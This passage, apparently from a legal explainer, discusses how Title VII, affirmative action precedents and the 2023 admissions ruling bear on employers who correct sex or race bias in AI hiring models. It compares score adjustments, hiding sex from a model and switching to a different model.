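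Bent argues that the ban doesn't cover algorithms that predict performance from facts about a person's history. Congress used the wider term "employment practice" elsewhere in Title VII, and the 1991 debates were about ability tests. Kim also thinks a model that reads résumés might fall outside the ban. This reading is respectable, but a court might see little difference between a test score and a model's rating out of 100 with a cutoff of 75. The reading is weaker still if the model grades a coding exercise.

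Courts have allowed physical fitness tests to set different cutoffs for men and women, such as thirty push-ups for men and fourteen for women, reasoning that their bodies differ. An employer could hardly use that reasoning to justify different cutoffs for men's and women's résumés.

If the ban doesn't apply, the man on 74 can still bring an ordinary disparate treatment claim. His case is easier than Nina's because he can point to the person who told the software to add six points for women, while she couldn't find anyone who had meant to treat her worse for being a woman. Bent thinks such an instruction shows the intent courts look for, even if its purpose was to prevent discrimination. The man's expert can also delete the instruction, run the files again and see who would have been chosen. An employer that corrects a model this way may therefore be easier to sue than one that never looked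 for a problem.

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) removed an obstacle that some of these plaintiffs used to face. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her agency had passed her over for a promotion in favour of a lesbian colleague, then demoted her and given her old job to a gay man. The lower courts ruled against her because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell summarizes the ruling as requiring every disparate treatment plaintiff to meet the same evidentiary standard. A man challenging a score adjustment therefore no longer has to meet a higher standard than a woman would, though *Ames* doesn't make such adjustments illegal.

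### Affirmative action or ordinary design?

Bent accepts that a correction using race or sex looks like discrimination at first sight, and defends it as voluntary affirmative action. The Supreme Court allowed an affirmative action plan for Black workers in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and one for women in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). In *Johnson*, the Court upheld a California county agency's decision to give a road dispatcher job to Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. The agency chose Joyce partly because none of its 238 skilled craft workers was a woman.

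Under these cases, a plan must respond to a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job and must not unnecessarily harm other workers. If it reserves a number of places, it must also be temporary. Bent would extend the defence to an employer that has no such imbalance but whose tests show that an uncorrected model would produce one.

The defence may fit the freight company if it has hardly any female dispatchers, but it is a poor fit for many of the biases researchers have found. If a model favours women for software jobs, a correction would add points for men, who have not traditionally been shut out of software.

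Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, write mainly about government bodies, which the Constitution binds directly. They expect courts to treat most debiasing methods as affirmative action, because the methods resemble the University of Michigan's practice of giving some minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150, which the Court struck down in 2003. They recommend relying instead on cases about government contracts, under which a government may use explicit racial preferences to repair its own past discrimination if it has strong evidence of that discrimination and fits the remedy to it.

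This could help a city whose model learned from biased ratings by the city's own supervisors, but it would do little for a city that rents a language model, because those stereotypes come from text written by people outside the city government. Kim also objects, on practical grounds, that a government that collects proof of its own discrimination invites lawsuits over it.

Kim thinks all three of these scholars begin in the wrong place, and that a court should first ask whether the correction treats anyone worse because of race. In many cases it doesn't. If a developer finds that supervisors underrated Black employees and removes those ratings from the training data, white applicants lose an advantage they were never entitled to. Kim cites *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool and then hired a woman. The court told the rejected male candidate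 that having to compete with more people was not a legal harm. Kim's article focuses on race, but this reasoning applies equally to sex under Title VII.

Kim expects courts to reject models that force each group's success rate to match its share of the population. But she argues that a model may sometimes use race even when it scores people, if the same fact means different things in different groups. In Ho and Xiang's example, minority students avoid elective computer science courses because they feel alienated in them. The number of courses a student has taken then predicts performance well for the majority but hardly at all for the minority, so a model that can't tell the groups apart will underrate good minority programmers.

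To defend such a model, Kim has to reject the change-one-thing test from *Bostock*. She would instead ask what would have happened if the designers had not considered race, and she points out that nobody can say, because they might have built any of many models. But if changing Andrew's sex and rerunning the model shows nothing about why he was rejected, it is hard to see why Nina could rely on the same test. The pension plan in *Manhart* also used sex to make more accurate predictions, and the Court held it unlawful.

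Bent and Kim are closer to agreement on choosing between models. Bent accepts that New Haven could have changed the weights of the written and oral exams in advance to reduce the racial gap, because the new weights would have applied to everyone. He is warier of a program that tries one neutral method after another until the numbers reach a target, since a court might call the target a quota.

### Since the 2023 admissions ruling

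In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two universities had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that race may never count against an applicant and "may not operate as a stereotype." HR Dive reports that lawyers expected the ruling to make employers more cautious too, although the case did not involve jobs or sex.

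Bent's defence has weakened the most. *Weber* and *Johnson* still bind the lower courts, and the law firm Husch Blackwell notes that only the Supreme Court can decide whether they remain good law. But Justice Gorsuch, concurring in the Harvard case, stressed that the statute covering universities uses much the same words as Title VII. Bent had also supported his proposed extension with EEOC guidelines from 1979, which let employers act against a disparity they expected a planned practice to cause. On June 29, 2026, the agency voted 2–1 to rescind those guidelines. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

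Ho and Xiang were right to distrust the university cases. The Court rejected the universities' diversity rationale but still recognized an interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Ho and Xiang's argument therefore still holds, but only for remedying that kind of discrimination.

Kim predicted in 2022 that the ruling would probably be confined to higher education and would leave room for removing bias from algorithms. So far that looks mostly right. The Court condemned weighing race in individual applications, but it did not condemn being aware of race when designing a procedure. In 2024 it declined to review a decision that let a Virginia high school adopt race-neutral admissions criteria partly to diversify its intake. But Kim's case for using race or sex when scoring people now looks much weaker. The government is also less sympathetic than it was. According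 to Amundsen Davis (2026), another law firm, the EEOC's enforcement plan signals that the agency will treat sex-conscious workplace programs as intentional discrimination.

### A model that ignores sex everywhere

A cautious developer might conclude that a model should always disregard sex. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle questions where group differences matter. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions. For half of them, the correct answer distinguished between two groups, and for the other half it treated the groups alike. One question asked which item a shop with a no-hats rule might forbid an interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab.

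The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 75 percent on the new measures, where random guessing would score about 33 percent. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognizing real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to look for differences also led them to report differences that didn't exist.

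Wang and colleagues changed the models' instructions, not their training, and did not report results for sex separately. They suspect that training contributes to the problem, because more capable models were no better at recognizing differences. Sex should not affect an applicant's score, but an employer may still need a model to recognize differences between men and women at work. A model that won't report that women are scarce among dispatchers can't help show the imbalance that *Johnson* requires. A model that can't recognize that people call women abrasive for conduct they admire in men can't find that stereotype in a batch of performance reviews.

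### The least risky repair

For a stereotype found before deployment, choosing a different model carries the least legal risk. Hiding applicants' sex from the model would be the hardest fix for a man to challenge, but the model would still deduct points for attending a women's college. Because the company now knows about that deduction, continuing to use the model would help a rejected woman prove intent. Adding points to women's scores would give a man nearly everything he needs to sue, and may also violate the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by sex.

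Choosing a different model before scoring anyone is consistent with what the Court said in *Ricci* about test design. The new model applies the same criteria to everyone, so changing the name on a man's file should not change his score. Switching models also helps the company defend against a disparate impact claim, because it has already adopted a less discriminatory alternative. The company can also hide names and pronouns, as long as it keeps the information it needs for testing.

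Apparently no court has ruled on a model chosen in this way. The company could undermine its defence by measuring accuracy against supervisors' ratings that were themselves biased, because the model that best predicts those ratings may also best reproduce the stereotype. It should measure accuracy against something else, such as on-time deliveries. It could also undermine its defence by trying models until half of those who pass are women, which would look like a quota. Its records should show that it rejected the first model for taking points off for a woman's name and a women's college, and that it would have done the same if the model had penalised men in this way.
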